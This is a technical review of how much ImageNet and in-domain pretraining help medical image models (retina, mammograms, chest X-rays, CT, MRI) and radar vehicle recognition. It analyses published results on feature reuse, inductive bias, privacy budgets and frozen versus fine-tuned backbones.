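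There is also evidence that FID can be unreliable on medical images. *M3-Score* (2026) cites a generator of simulated medical images that had a good FID but did not reproduce statistics relevant to image quality. In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024), Konz, Osuala and colleagues found that FID captures anatomy poorly and replaced its learned features with 464 hand-designed measures of brightness and texture.

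Retraining the feature network on medical images may not help, however. *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (Woodland, Castelo and colleagues, 2023) compared distance-based rankings of 16 image generators with the judgement of medical specialists. Distances based on ImageNet networks ranked the four chest X-ray generators in the same order as the radiologists did. Distances based on networks trained on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, gave unstable rankings, and for liver CT they placed the specialists' favourite generator among the worst.

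Woodland and colleagues compared real and artificial scans of the same organ, which is easier than deciding whether mammograms or retinal images are more like the photographs in ImageNet. It makes some sense to predict transfer from how an ImageNet network represents medical images. But FID compares whole distributions of images and ignores the labels, so a dataset can be close to ImageNet overall even when the diagnosis depends on details that ImageNet features leave out.

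### Large gains and tiny ones

Each cell below gives the scores from random weights, from statistics only and from ImageNet weights, in that order.

| Dataset | Images | FID | DeiT-S | Swin-T | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (kappa) | 3,662 | 160 | 0.684 / 0.721 / 0.894 | 0.689 / 0.722 / 0.906 | 0.835 / 0.796 / 0.873 | 0.845 / 0.848 / 0.888 |
| Mammograms (AUROC) | 10,239 | 155 | 0.907 / 0.895 / 0.949 | 0.898 / 0.900 / 0.961 | 0.923 / 0.907 / 0.939 | 0.919 / 0.933 / 0.957 |
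| Skin (recall) | 25,331 | 141 | 0.576 / 0.607 / 0.824 | 0.597 / 0.654 / 0.833 | 0.668 / 0.629 / 0.758 | 0.664 / 0.635 / 0.795 |
| Chest X-rays (AUROC) | 224,316 | 181 | 0.740 / 0.734 / 0.792 | 0.780 / 0.785 / 0.805 | 0.794 / 0.787 / 0.797 | 0.796 / 0.794 / 0.800 |
| Lymph nodes (AUROC) | 327,680 | 202 | 0.921 / 0.916 / 0.962 | 0.936 / 0.948 / 0.968 | 0.956 / 0.956 / 0.958 | 0.948 / 0.959 / 0.960 |

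On chest X-rays, ResNet-50 reproduces the 2019 result almost exactly, scoring 0.796 from random weights and 0.800 from ImageNet weights. On skin lesions, ImageNet weights raise its score from 0.664 to 0.795. The two gains are not directly comparable because one is in AUROC and the other in recall. As a rough adjustment, ImageNet weights close 2% of the gap to a perfect score on chest X-rays and 39% on skin lesions. The 2019 finding holds up on chest X-rays, but it would have misled anyone building a skin lesion classifier with ResNet-50.

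The gain from ImageNet weights also depends on the network. On the same chest X-rays, they raise DeiT-S's score from 0.740 to 0.792, a gain 13 times that of ResNet-50. On the small retinal dataset, they raise it from 0.684 to 0.894.

A network that gains a lot from pretraining may still not be the best choice. On chest X-rays, DeiT-S with ImageNet weights scores slightly lower than ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Much of the transformers' gain only makes up for how poorly they do without pretraining. *Is it Time to Replace CNNs with Transformers for Medical Images?* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of three medical datasets, found that convolutional networks did better when both kinds were trained from scratch, but that transformers were about equal once both had ImageNet weights.

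### Reused features or a good scale?

The statistics-only start shows how much of the gain from pretraining comes from the scale of the weights. For DeiT-S on retinal photographs, full pretraining raises the score from 0.684 to 0.894, a gain of 0.210. Statistics alone raise it to 0.721, a gain of 0.037, or about 18% of the full gain. The remaining 0.173 depends on the arrangement of the pretrained weights, and Matsoukas and colleagues attribute it to reused features. On skin lesions, statistics account for about 13% of DeiT-S's gain. Both shares are far below the 73% that the 2019 study found for ResNet-50 with 10,000 retinal images.

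Matsoukas and colleagues agree with the 2019 study that the small gains for convolutional networks on the two largest datasets come largely from the statistics of the pretrained weights. Their own scores only partly support this. On lymph nodes, statistics supply 0.011 of ResNet-50's 0.012 gain, but Inception-v3 gains nothing from them. On chest X-rays, both networks score slightly lower when started from statistics than from ordinary random weights. The statistics-only start is worse than the random one in nine of the table's 20 cells.

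Georgiou and colleagues found the same thing, much more strongly, in transformers that generate CT and MRI images. They compared generated scans with real ones using FID, where lower is better. One model scored 41 from random weights, 32 from ImageNet weights and 63 from matched statistics. A second model scored 19, 16 and 51. Copying the scale of trained weights without their structure can evidently make results worse. In the five-dataset study, the learning rate may also have contributed, because the statistics-only networks had random weights but trained at the lower rate that suited real ImageNet weights.

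The study's headline evidence for feature reuse is a strong correlation: the more a network gains from ImageNet, the more it appears to reuse features. This is less impressive than it sounds. The team measured the gain as the ImageNet score divided by the random score, and reuse as

(ImageNet score − statistics score) / ImageNet score

In most cells, the statistics score is close to the random score, so both formulas compare nearly the same two numbers and are bound to rise together. The statistics score stays this close even where ImageNet weights help a great deal, which is more informative than the formulas rising together. If scale were the main benefit of those weights, the statistics alone would have closed most of the gap.

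### Four factors, and the cells that don't fit

Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that ImageNet weights help more when the dataset is small, when its images are similar to ImageNet's, and when the network has a weak inductive bias, meaning that its design builds in few assumptions about images before training. They conclude that the weights also help more when the network is large, but to a lesser extent.

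There is good evidence from outside the table that **data size** affects how much ImageNet weights help. In the 2019 study, ResNet-50 gained much more from them with 5,000 retinal photographs than with the full training set, although the disease and image type were the same. The five datasets can't test this as cleanly because they differ in much more than size. All four networks gain more on skin lesions than on retinas, although the skin dataset is seven times larger. DeiT-S also gains more AUROC on chest X-rays (0.052) than on mammograms (0.042), although the X-ray dataset has 22 times as many images.

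Distance from ImageNet could explain the skin result, since skin photographs have the lowest FID. But the two largest datasets are also the two most distant, so a small gain on either could be due to size or distance. The team did not train on subsets of the large datasets, which would have helped separate the two. If both factors reduce the gain, models should gain less on the lymph node dataset than on CheXpert, because it is larger and farther from ImageNet. However, Swin-T gains 0.032 on lymph nodes and 0.025 on CheXpert, and ResNet-50 gains 0.012 and 0.004. These differences are not large compared with the variation between runs, but neither model shows the expected smaller gain on lymph nodes.

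CheXpert may be an unusual dataset. With ImageNet weights, all four networks score between 0.792 and 0.805 on it, so something other than the starting weights, perhaps label errors, could be limiting the scores. If so, little would improve results on CheXpert, which is the dataset most often used to argue that ImageNet weights don't help.

**Inductive bias** has the clearest support in the table, where both transformers gain more than both convolutional networks on every dataset. The team's finer ranking, from DeiT-S (weakest bias) through Swin-T and Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 (strongest), does not hold within either family. ResNet-50 gains more than Inception-v3 on all five datasets, and Swin-T gains more than DeiT-S on retinas and mammograms.

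**Capacity**, the size of the network, has a weaker effect. The team repeated the experiments with three sizes of DeiT and three of ResNet and saw slightly larger gains in larger models. Ke and colleagues had found larger gains in smaller models across 16 convolutional networks on CheXpert, so size alone is a poor guide to whether pretraining will help.

### Why transformers need pretraining more

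A convolutional network applies small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the whole image. It therefore treats nearby pixels as related from the first training step, and a filter that detects a red dot in one part of a retinal image also detects it elsewhere. These two assumptions are called locality and translation equivariance.

For a standard transformer, a 224 × 224 image is a set of 196 patches. In each attention layer, patch i computes a query vector q_i, and every patch j supplies a key k_j and a value v_j. The output for patch i is a weighted sum of all the values:

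output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

and d is the length of the vectors. Nothing in this formula favours patches that are close together. Position enters only as a set of learned numbers added to each patch, and Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), who introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, note that at the start of training these numbers carry no information about where patches lie in two dimensions. The network has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours.

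Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, scored a few points below ResNets of similar size. They matched or beat the ResNets only after pretraining on 14 million to 300 million photographs. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured the distance between image patches that exchange information. After pretraining on 300 million photographs, the lowest layers of large transformers combined both nearby and distant patches. With only ImageNet's 1.28 million, the large models did not learn to attend locally in those layers and performed much worse.

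DeiT-S is far smaller than those models, and ImageNet seems to be enough for it. Matsoukas and colleagues measured the same distances after fine-tuning on medical images. With ImageNet weights, the early layers of DeiT-S used a mixture of local and global attention. When the model started from only the statistics of those weights, attention was global throughout, even after training on the large datasets. A few thousand retinal photographs, or even a couple of hundred thousand X-rays, were apparently too few for the network to learn the local focus that a convolutional network has by design. *Color Fundus Photography Analysis* (2026), a review of AI for retinal photographs, gives much the same reason why pretraining is important for medical transformers.

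However, vision models don't always need built-in locality. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), transformers that treated every pixel as a separate unit, with no built-in locality, outperformed versions that had it. Built-in assumptions help most when there are too few images to learn from, as is usual in medicine.

If this explanation is right, a transformer should benefit most from the ImageNet weights in its early layers. Matsoukas and colleagues tested this by copying ImageNet weights into the first n blocks and initializing the rest from the statistics of the pretrained weights. Copying the first few blocks improved DeiT-S sharply, and copying more helped little. Convolutional networks improved modestly with each additional block on the smaller datasets and hardly at all on the two largest.

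ImageNet weights also changed less than other weights during fine-tuning, which the team counted as evidence of reuse. This evidence is weaker because a small change can be crucial. Georgiou and colleagues reset the first transformer block of a fine-tuned image generator to its original ImageNet weights. FID rose by about 170, far more than when they reset any other block, even though the first block had changed less than the deeper ones.

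The early-layer result can be used to make the network smaller. Matsoukas and colleagues kept only the first five of DeiT-S's 12 blocks, with their ImageNet weights, and fine-tuned this shorter network on all five datasets. It needed about half the memory and computing of the full network. It scored 0.012 lower than the full network on skin lesions and the same or slightly higher on the other four datasets.

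## Pretraining on medical images instead of photographs

If ImageNet weights help more when the target images resemble photographs, pretraining on medical images might work better for medical tasks. Hospitals hold millions of scans, and self-supervised learning can use them without labels. In direct comparisons, pretraining on the same kind of scan as the target usually helps, though often by only a point or two once all the weights are fine-tuned. Pretraining on a different kind of scan is often worse than pretraining on photographs.

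### Chest X-rays, retinal scans and CT slices

Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, tested how closely pretraining images must match the target images. The target was ChestX-ray14, a set of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Krones took a small vision transformer with ImageNet weights and trained it further on 100,000 unlabelled images from one of three other sources: chest X-rays from a different hospital, slices of chest CT scans, or OCT scans, which use reflected light to show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Over 1,000 passes through these images, the network learned to restore hidden parts of each one. Krones then fine-tuned it on 75,312 labelled NIH X-rays, repeating the fine-tuning five times, and tested it on X-rays from NIH and from hospitals in Vietnam, Spain and California.

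The scores below are AUROCs. The NIH column averages all 14 findings, and the other columns cover only five common ones.

| Network and pretraining | NIH | Hanoi | San Juan | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.648 | 0.591 | 0.747 | 0.625 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 0.778 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
| Transformer, ImageNet then chest X-rays | 0.804 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.749 |
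| Transformer, ImageNet then retinal OCT | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.877 | 0.723 |
| Transformer, ImageNet then chest CT | 0.761 | 0.770 | 0.872 | 0.719 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.852 | 0.872 | 0.712 |

Only pretraining on chest X-rays gave better results at NIH than pretraining on ImageNet. The small drop after pretraining on retinal scans could be noise, but the drop after chest CT is about five times the standard deviation between fine-tuning runs. This is surprising, because chest CT also uses X-rays and shows the same organs as a chest X-ray. But a chest X-ray flattens the whole depth of the chest into one picture, while a CT slice is a cross-section, so the heart and ribs have quite different shapes in the two. Krones also counted every slice as a separate image, so the 100,000 CT images contain many near-duplicates.

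Krones suggests that the extra training made the network forget what it had learned from photographs. Results from models that skipped ImageNet support this. A transformer pretrained from random weights on retinal scans alone scored 0.774 after fine-tuning, about the same as one that had started from ImageNet weights. For CT, the scores were 0.757 from random weights and 0.761 from ImageNet weights. Hardly any of the benefit of ImageNet was left after 1,000 passes. However, Krones reports no run with 1,000 further passes over photographs, so the training method may have caused some of the damage.

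Pretraining on chest X-rays alone gave a score of 0.797, higher than the 0.778 from ImageNet, even though it used no labels and about a thirteenth as many images. The highest NIH score, 0.811, came from pretraining on 100,000 of NIH's own X-rays, but this was not quite a fair test. The NIH training and validation sets together contain only 86,524 images, so the 100,000 must have included at least 13,476 test images, though without their labels.

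The last row of the table is the most relevant to deciding whether to collect X-rays for pretraining. An ImageNet-initialised ResNet-50 with no medical pretraining scored 0.803 at NIH, level with the transformer pretrained on 100,000 extra X-rays. At the other hospitals, the transformer led by 0.028 to 0.062. Part of that lead comes from the choice of findings, since the transformer also led by 0.012 at NIH on the same five findings. The rest suggests that matched pretraining can improve performance at new hospitals even when it doesn't at the original one.

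### A million CT slices against a million photographs

In Krones's experiment, the chest X-ray stage added more training as well as a new kind of image. Jonske, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Why does my medical AI look at pictures of birds?*, came closer to changing only the images. They built RadNet-12M, a dataset of 12 million slices from 90,663 CT scans at University Hospital Essen, and took a subset of 1.28 million to match ImageNet's size. They trained each ResNet-50 from random weights for 100 passes without labels, teaching it to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image.

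Neighbouring CT slices look much alike, so 1.28 million slices contain less information than 1.28 million photographs. Jonske and colleagues estimated that a fair comparison might need up to 3.8 times as many slices. They interpolated between the results of their two CT networks instead of training a network on a dataset of that size.

The main target task was to name the body region in a CT slice. After fine-tuning, the interpolated accuracy was 93.95% with medical pretraining and 93.54% with ImageNet pretraining, a relative gain of 0.44%. If the two sources were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 54% of the time (p = 0.541). With a linear probe on the frozen backbone, the scores were 95.05% for medical pretraining and 93.12% for ImageNet, a relative gain of 2.07% (p = 0.025).

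The test favoured CT because the pretraining and target slices came from the same collection, and recognising an abdomen is far easier than finding a tumour in one. The fine-tuned result is also hard to interpret because the CT networks scored higher when frozen, which suggests that the fine-tuning settings were poor. The team used one set of training settings per task to keep the comparison even, and had to lower the learning rate for this task because training was unstable.

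Pretraining on the full 12 million slices raised the fine-tuned score to 94.54%, one point above ImageNet pretraining, but used more than nine times as many images. The leads over ImageNet were even smaller on a second CT task, outlining livers and liver tumours.

Pretraining on CT gave no advantage on other types of scan. On chest X-rays, the ImageNet network had an AUROC of 0.754, compared with 0.756 after pretraining on 1.28 million CT slices and 0.743 after 12 million. On brain MRI, the ImageNet network usually scored higher. A network pretrained for 50 passes on ImageNet and then 50 on CT generally did worse, even on CT tasks, than one pretrained for all 100 on CT. A network pretrained on a mixture of the two came close to the networks pretrained on a single source but did not beat them.

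### RadImageNet and the attempts to repeat its result

RadImageNet is the best-known replacement for ImageNet in radiology. It contains CT, MRI and ultrasound images from 131,872 patients and uses 165 labels drawn from radiologists' readings. In *RadImageNet*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2022) pretrained four convolutional networks on the dataset and compared them with ImageNet-pretrained versions on eight tasks. The networks pretrained on RadImageNet had a higher average AUROC on all eight, by 0.9 to 9.4 points. The largest gain was on the smallest dataset, 349 ultrasound images of thyroid nodules.

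Each of these figures is an average over 24 settings, because Mei and colleagues trained each of the four networks with six combinations of learning rate and frozen layers. In 16 of the 24, they froze all or most of the backbone. They found that training every layer consistently worked best, so an engineer would not choose most of these settings.

Juodelyte and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet-50 on seven tasks, and ImageNet pretraining gave the best score on six. On breast ultrasound, the best AUROC was 95.1% with ImageNet and 91.0% with RadImageNet. The exception was knee MRI, where ImageNet reached 97.1% and RadImageNet reached 97.3%. Two of the tasks used skin photographs and microscope images, which RadImageNet doesn't contain, but ImageNet also led on four of the five radiology tasks.

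Different training settings may explain the disagreement. Mei and colleagues trained for 30 passes, while Juodelyte and colleagues allowed up to 200 at a much lower learning rate. They recommend higher learning rates for RadImageNet than for ImageNet, so their fixed rate may have favoured ImageNet. They see their result as evidence of how sensitive these comparisons are and do not conclude that photographs are the better source.

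Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026), in *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*, added another radiology collection, RadiologyNET, which has 1.9 million images, 54% of them CT. They ran every combination ten times and measured F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right. ImageNet had the highest F1 in 12 of the 15 combinations of network and task. RadiologyNET was best in the other three, all on chest CT, the task with the fewest images (944) and the closest match to RadiologyNET's contents.

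RadImageNet did worse. It trailed both other collections on brain MRI with every network tested, even though nearly half of its images are MRI. On chest CT, a DenseNet-121 with RadImageNet weights had an F1 of 0.17, compared with 0.79 from random weights. The same network failed in nine of ten runs on brain MRI, although it trained normally from every other starting point. Kršul and colleagues suspect that the cause is the particular set of weights or the fine-tuning settings. A failure this severe is probably weak evidence about whether radiology images are useful for pretraining.

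RadImageNet does better than ImageNet when the backbone is frozen. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss* (2026) compares frozen backbones on the four small tasks from the original study (two kinds of knee injury, breast lesions and thyroid nodules) and reports a higher F1 for RadImageNet than for ImageNet on all four, using ResNet-50 for both. In *ProtoCAM* (2026), where the network adapted to a few breast ultrasound images at a time, the two were effectively tied, with best scores of 90.96% for ImageNet and 90.79% for RadImageNet.

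This is the same pattern as in the Essen study, where the advantage of CT pretraining was clearest with a frozen backbone. Full fine-tuning lets an ImageNet network develop the features it lacks. (Accuracy is not the only reason to prefer one set of weights, since they may also differ in how readily they pick up shortcuts.)

### When privacy limits what training can change

Freezing is one way to limit how much a backbone learns from the target images. Differential privacy is another. It is a mathematical guarantee that no single training image can have much influence on the finished model, which protects patients if someone tries to reconstruct their scans from the weights. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one image, and let M be the training procedure. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible finished models,

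P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The number ε is the privacy budget. If δ is ignored, a budget of 1 means that one image can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, while a budget of 9 allows a factor of about 8,100. The usual training method caps the size of each image's contribution to an update and then adds random noise to the total.

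Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, fine-tuned a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Small on each of five chest X-ray datasets, 591,884 images in all. They compared five sets of starting weights. These are the average AUROCs, in per cent:

| Starting weights | No privacy | Budget of at most 1 |
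|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 84.6 | 66.8 |
| DINOv3, web images without labels | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| Chest X-rays, with labels | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| Chest X-rays, with labels and private pretraining | 84.4 | 77.2 |

Pretraining on labelled chest X-rays beat pretraining on labelled photographs by 2.6 points without privacy protection and by 15.3 points at the strictest privacy budget. Changing the training objective from ImageNet's labels to DINOv3's self-supervised learning added 1.2 points without privacy protection and 6.4 at the strictest budget. The type of image therefore mattered more than twice as much as the objective. Image type had its largest effect on the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training X-rays from Vietnam. On that dataset, the lead of chest X-rays over ImageNet grew from 5.8 points without privacy protection to 31.1 at the strictest budget.

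The team's explanation is that a network that already recognises findings in X-rays needs only small changes, which the noise disturbs less. However, this network had an unusual head start because it was pretrained on the same five categories as the target task and kept the final layer that predicts them. In seven of the private runs that started from X-ray weights, the model was best after its first pass through the training data. The X-ray networks also trained at half the learning rate of the others under privacy, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the pretraining images from that of the training settings.

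Dataset size also confounds the measured effect of the objective, because DINOv3's features came from about 1.7 billion web images and ImageNet has 1.28 million. The privacy study also didn't include a self-supervised network pretrained on chest X-rays, because none was publicly available for ConvNeXt. In Krones's results, when pretraining started from random weights, the transformer scored 0.797 after self-supervised pretraining on chest X-rays and 0.723 after pretraining on labelled X-rays from the same source. The objective made a larger difference there than the choice between chest X-rays and retinal scans, so the ranking in the privacy study may not hold for other networks.

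The 15.3-point lead also applies only to full fine-tuning. LoRA trains far fewer weights and so adds less noise in total. In private training on two of the datasets, ImageNet networks gained 10.0 points on average with LoRA, and X-ray networks gained 2.6. The best private ImageNet network was still 1.2 to 14.8 points behind the fully fine-tuned X-ray network, depending on the dataset and budget.

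The pretraining X-rays are patient data too, and the last row of the table shows the results when pretraining also protects their privacy. At the strictest privacy budget, private pretraining scored about five points lower than non-private pretraining but still beat DINOv3 by four. A hospital that needs a strict guarantee for both sets of patients is therefore better off pretraining on X-rays than on photographs. A hospital that trains without privacy has much less to gain from using X-rays.

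### Image type, dataset size, labels and training length

These experiments all compare medical images with photographs, but other things usually change as well.

| Study | Photographs | Medical images | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krones | 1.28 million | 100,000 from one source | The medical stage adds 1,000 passes without labels |
| Jonske and colleagues | 1.28 million | 1.28 million or 12 million CT slices | Many slices are nearly identical; method and number of passes are the same |
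| Kršul and colleagues | 1.28 million, 1,000 classes | 1.3 million with 165 labels, or 1.9 million with 36 automatic labels | The weights come from different training runs |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | 1.28 million, 1,000 classes | 153,255 chest X-rays | The pretraining labels match the target labels |

The Essen study has the fewest differences and found one of the smallest gains after fine-tuning, so the larger gains elsewhere may not be due to image type alone. In the privacy study, for instance, if the network had been pretrained on the same X-rays with unrelated labels, its lead might have been smaller.

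The size of a pretraining dataset can matter more than how closely its images resemble the target images. Jonske and colleagues cite an experiment by Cherti and Jitsev in which networks pretrained on 14 million photographs did better on X-ray tasks than networks pretrained on about 873,000 X-rays. Because there were 16 times as many photographs as X-rays, the experiment doesn't show which type of image is better per picture. On this evidence, though, the photograph-pretrained network is the better choice for a team that can download it and would have to train the X-ray network itself.

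Medical collections also tend to be less varied than their size suggests. One CT scan can supply over a hundred slices of the same patient, and all of RadNet came from one hospital. ImageNet's photographs cover 1,000 kinds of object in many settings. *ProtoCAM* suggests that this variety may explain why ImageNet did well on ultrasound, but the experiment did not test this.

*Effective Feature Learning for 3D Medical Registration via Domain-Specialized DINO Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining on three-dimensional medical scans beat photograph-trained DINOv2 at registration, the task of lining up two scans of the same anatomy. Because photographs are two-dimensional, the advantage may come as much from the added depth as from the medical content.

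### Why "medical" is not one domain

CT, MRI, ultrasound and retinal photography are grouped together because doctors use them, but how well a network pretrained on one type of image transfers to another depends on whether the same patterns are informative in both. MRI has no fixed brightness scale like that of CT, and the same fluid can look bright or dark depending on the sequence of radio pulses the scanner runs. Ultrasound images contain speckle, as radar images do, and in that respect are closer to radar than to CT.

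The Essen study shows how much this can reduce performance. Its brain MRI task was to outline tumours, scored by Dice, which is 1 when the predicted outline matches the doctor's exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. With the pretrained half of the network frozen, ImageNet features scored 0.873 on the tumour core, compared with 0.784 for features from 1.28 million CT slices and 0.820 for features from 12 million. After fine-tuning, all three scores were within 0.006 of each other.

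Some of that gap may come from how the images fill the network's input channels rather than from the difference between CT and MRI. The CT networks learned from one grey image copied into three channels, but the MRI task put a different sequence in each channel. Georgiou and colleagues had the same mismatch when they trained a network to generate multi-channel brain MRI. Starting directly from ImageNet gave an FID of 40, where lower is better. Adding a training stage on single-channel images from the same brain MRI dataset worsened the FID to 51, and adding one on a separate radiology dataset worsened it to 75. When the target had only one channel, the radiology stage did no harm. Pretraining on images of the same organ from the same scanner could therefore still reduce performance if those images fill the channels differently.

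CT pretraining can help with MRI, at least compared with no pretraining. Jiang and Veeraraghavan (2026), in *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks*, pretrained transformers on 10,412 three-dimensional CT scans, then fine-tuned them to outline organs and tumours in both CT and MRI. Compared with starting from random weights, their best method raised the Dice score for lung tumours from 0.61 to 0.725 on CT and from 0.625 to 0.79 on MRI. The gain was larger on MRI than on CT, although the MRI test set had only 17 scans.

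The change of modality hurt performance when labels were scarce. With five or ten labelled scans, the networks fell further short of their full performance on MRI organs than on CT organs, and fine-tuning changed their features more on MRI. Pretraining methods that hide patches of an image and restore them transferred well to both modalities, while matching altered copies of an image, the approach used in Essen, was among the weaker methods. This may be another reason the Essen networks did poorly on MRI.

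Jiang and Veeraraghavan did not test a network pretrained on photographs or on MRI, so their experiment doesn't show whether CT was a good choice for MRI or only better than no pretraining. The Essen results fit the second explanation. With a tenth of the brain MRI training data, the Dice score for the enhancing part of the tumour was 0.761 from random weights, 0.796 after pretraining on 1.28 million CT slices and 0.815 after pretraining on ImageNet.

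Even pretraining on the same organ and type of scanner may not be enough. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) tested whether the features that distinguish MRI sequences in some brain datasets also distinguish them in others. Two models pretrained on brain MRI did not do significantly better than an untrained network, while two with broader pretraining beat it on all ten held-out datasets. Telling sequences apart depends on overall contrast, so the result may not carry over to small signs of disease, but it suggests that a network pretrained on a narrow collection can learn features specific to those datasets along with the anatomy.

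The benefit of pretraining on X-rays also varies among chest X-ray datasets. In the privacy study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained on four of the five datasets at a time and tested on the remaining one. At the strictest privacy budget, the X-ray weights beat the ImageNet weights on four of the held-out datasets. ImageNet was slightly ahead, at 67.4% to 66.2%, on the dataset that came mainly from intensive care in Aachen. The X-rays used for pretraining came from emergency department patients.

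## Web-trained models on radar targets, before and after adaptation

In medical imaging, in-domain pretraining helped most when the backbone stayed frozen, and its advantage shrank after fine-tuning. The same pattern holds for radar, but the differences are much larger. Inkawhich tested 16 pretrained backbones on ten vehicle-recognition tasks. With frozen features, the web-trained DINOv2 averaged 29.5%, less than half the score of the same network after further training on radar images. After LoRA fine-tuning, their scores were within two points.

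### Ten tasks from three datasets

Two of the tasks use MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s with 14,557 radar images of ten vehicle types. Each vehicle stands on grass in the centre of its image. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies of radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR. But *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that networks now reach about 99% on its standard test and can recognise many of the vehicles from the background alone. In the standard test, networks are trained on images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and tested on images taken at 15°, which is almost the same view. A harder version tests at 30°.

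Another task uses SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs measured radar images of MSTAR's vehicle types with simulated ones. Inkawhich trained on the simulated images and tested on the measured ones. An air force would face this problem if it had a 3D model of a foreign vehicle but no radar images of it.

The other seven tasks come from ATRNet-STAR, a dataset from a team at China's National University of Defense Technology, who used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. The published total of 194,324 images includes nearly every image twice, once as the radar recorded it and once projected onto the ground. Inkawhich used the roughly 97,000 projected images.

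Two of these seven tasks keep the conditions the same. SOC-40 is a random split of all 40 types, with 70% of the images for training. SOC-50 adds MSTAR's ten types and has about a quarter as many training images. The other five each change one condition:

- **Azimuth:** the training views come from a 60° sector around the vehicle and the test views from the other 300°.
- **Depression angle:** training is at 15° and testing at 30°, 45° and 60°.
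- **Scene:** the training vehicles stand on sandstone or bare soil, and the test vehicles are in a city, a factory or woodland, where buildings and trees can hide them or add echoes.
- **Band:** the radar's wavelength changes from 3.1 cm (X band) to 2.1 cm (Ku band).
- **Polarisation:** this is the direction in which the wave's electric field vibrates. The training images come from pulses sent and received horizontally, and the test images from the other three combinations of horizontal and vertical.

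Changes of angle should be hard because a corner that sends the pulse straight back from one direction may send nothing back from another, so the bright points in the image move or vanish. The band and polarisation tests are probably easier than they sound. The radar recorded four polarisations of each view, and the dataset has almost equal numbers of X-band and Ku-band images outside the city, so a test image often shows a vehicle in the same place and from the same angle as a training image.

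SOC-40 has a similar weakness. If Liu and colleagues split the data image by image, as their description suggests, about 97% (1 − 0.3³) of the test images have another polarisation of the same view in the training set. A score near 100% on SOC-40 is therefore weak evidence that a network can recognise vehicles from new views.

### Frozen features

Inkawhich first tested every frozen backbone with a nearest-neighbour classifier. He measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common vehicles count no more than rare ones. The table shows the average over all ten tasks for eight of the 16 backbones.

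| Backbone | Weights (millions) | Pretraining images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 | ImageNet, with labels | 26.8% |
| DINOv2 base | 86 | Web images | 29.5% |
| DINOv3 large | 304 | 1.7 billion web images | 30.8% |
| DINOv3 large, satellite version | 304 | About 500 million satellite photographs | 25.6% |
| DINOv3, largest version | 6,716 | 1.7 billion web images | 34.4% |
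| SARATR-X | 66 | ImageNet, then radar | 43.2% |
| SAR-SimCLR | 11 | About 100,000 radar images | 60.3% |
| DINOv2 base, further trained on radar | 86 | Web images, then about 110,000 radar images | 61.6% |

The largest DINOv3 has 280 times as many weights as the ImageNet ResNet-50 but scores only 7.6 points higher. SAR-SimCLR has about 1/600 as many weights as that DINOv3 and scores 26 points higher. With frozen features, training on a modest collection of radar images helped much more than using more web images and a bigger network.

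In Inkawhich's plot of the SAMPLE features, off-the-shelf DINOv2 grouped the images by whether they were simulated or measured instead of by vehicle type. A measured tank's nearest neighbours were therefore little help in identifying it, and accuracy was 20.6%, where guessing gives 10%. After further training on unlabelled radar images, the features grouped largely by vehicle, and accuracy rose to 59.5%.

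SAR-SimCLR, from the earlier paper *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023), is a small convolutional network trained to match altered copies of unlabelled radar images. About 90% of its training images show ship-like targets and none shows an MSTAR vehicle, yet its frozen features get 98.4% on the standard MSTAR test. Most of what it learned from ships must therefore have been about radar images in general.

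The paper mentions no photographs in SAR-SimCLR's training. The radar-trained DINOv2 started from web-trained weights and is eight times as large as SAR-SimCLR, but it scores only 1.3 points higher. Nearly all of that lead comes from three tasks, which change the viewing angle on MSTAR, the azimuth on ATRNet-STAR, and the scene. The small gap suggests that the photographs contributed little to the frozen features, but the two networks also differ in design and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the photographs' effect.

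### Why satellite photographs did not help

The version of DINOv3 trained on satellite photographs did worse than the web-trained version of the same size on all ten tasks, even though satellites and radar aircraft both view the ground from above. The largest drop was on the standard MSTAR test, from 69.2% to 51.0%.

Inkawhich's explanation is that a network learns about scenes, such as fields, roads and towns, from satellite photographs and about objects from web images. All ten tasks require the network to identify one object in a small, close-up image. A car covers only a few pixels in most satellite photographs, whereas in ATRNet-STAR it is about 30 resolution cells long. The explanation is plausible, but he did not test it, and the web version was also trained on more than three times as many images. Satellite photographs are still made with light, so training on them doesn't prepare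 a network for speckle, layover or isolated bright points.

The result might be different for mapping land use or floods, where the whole scene matters.

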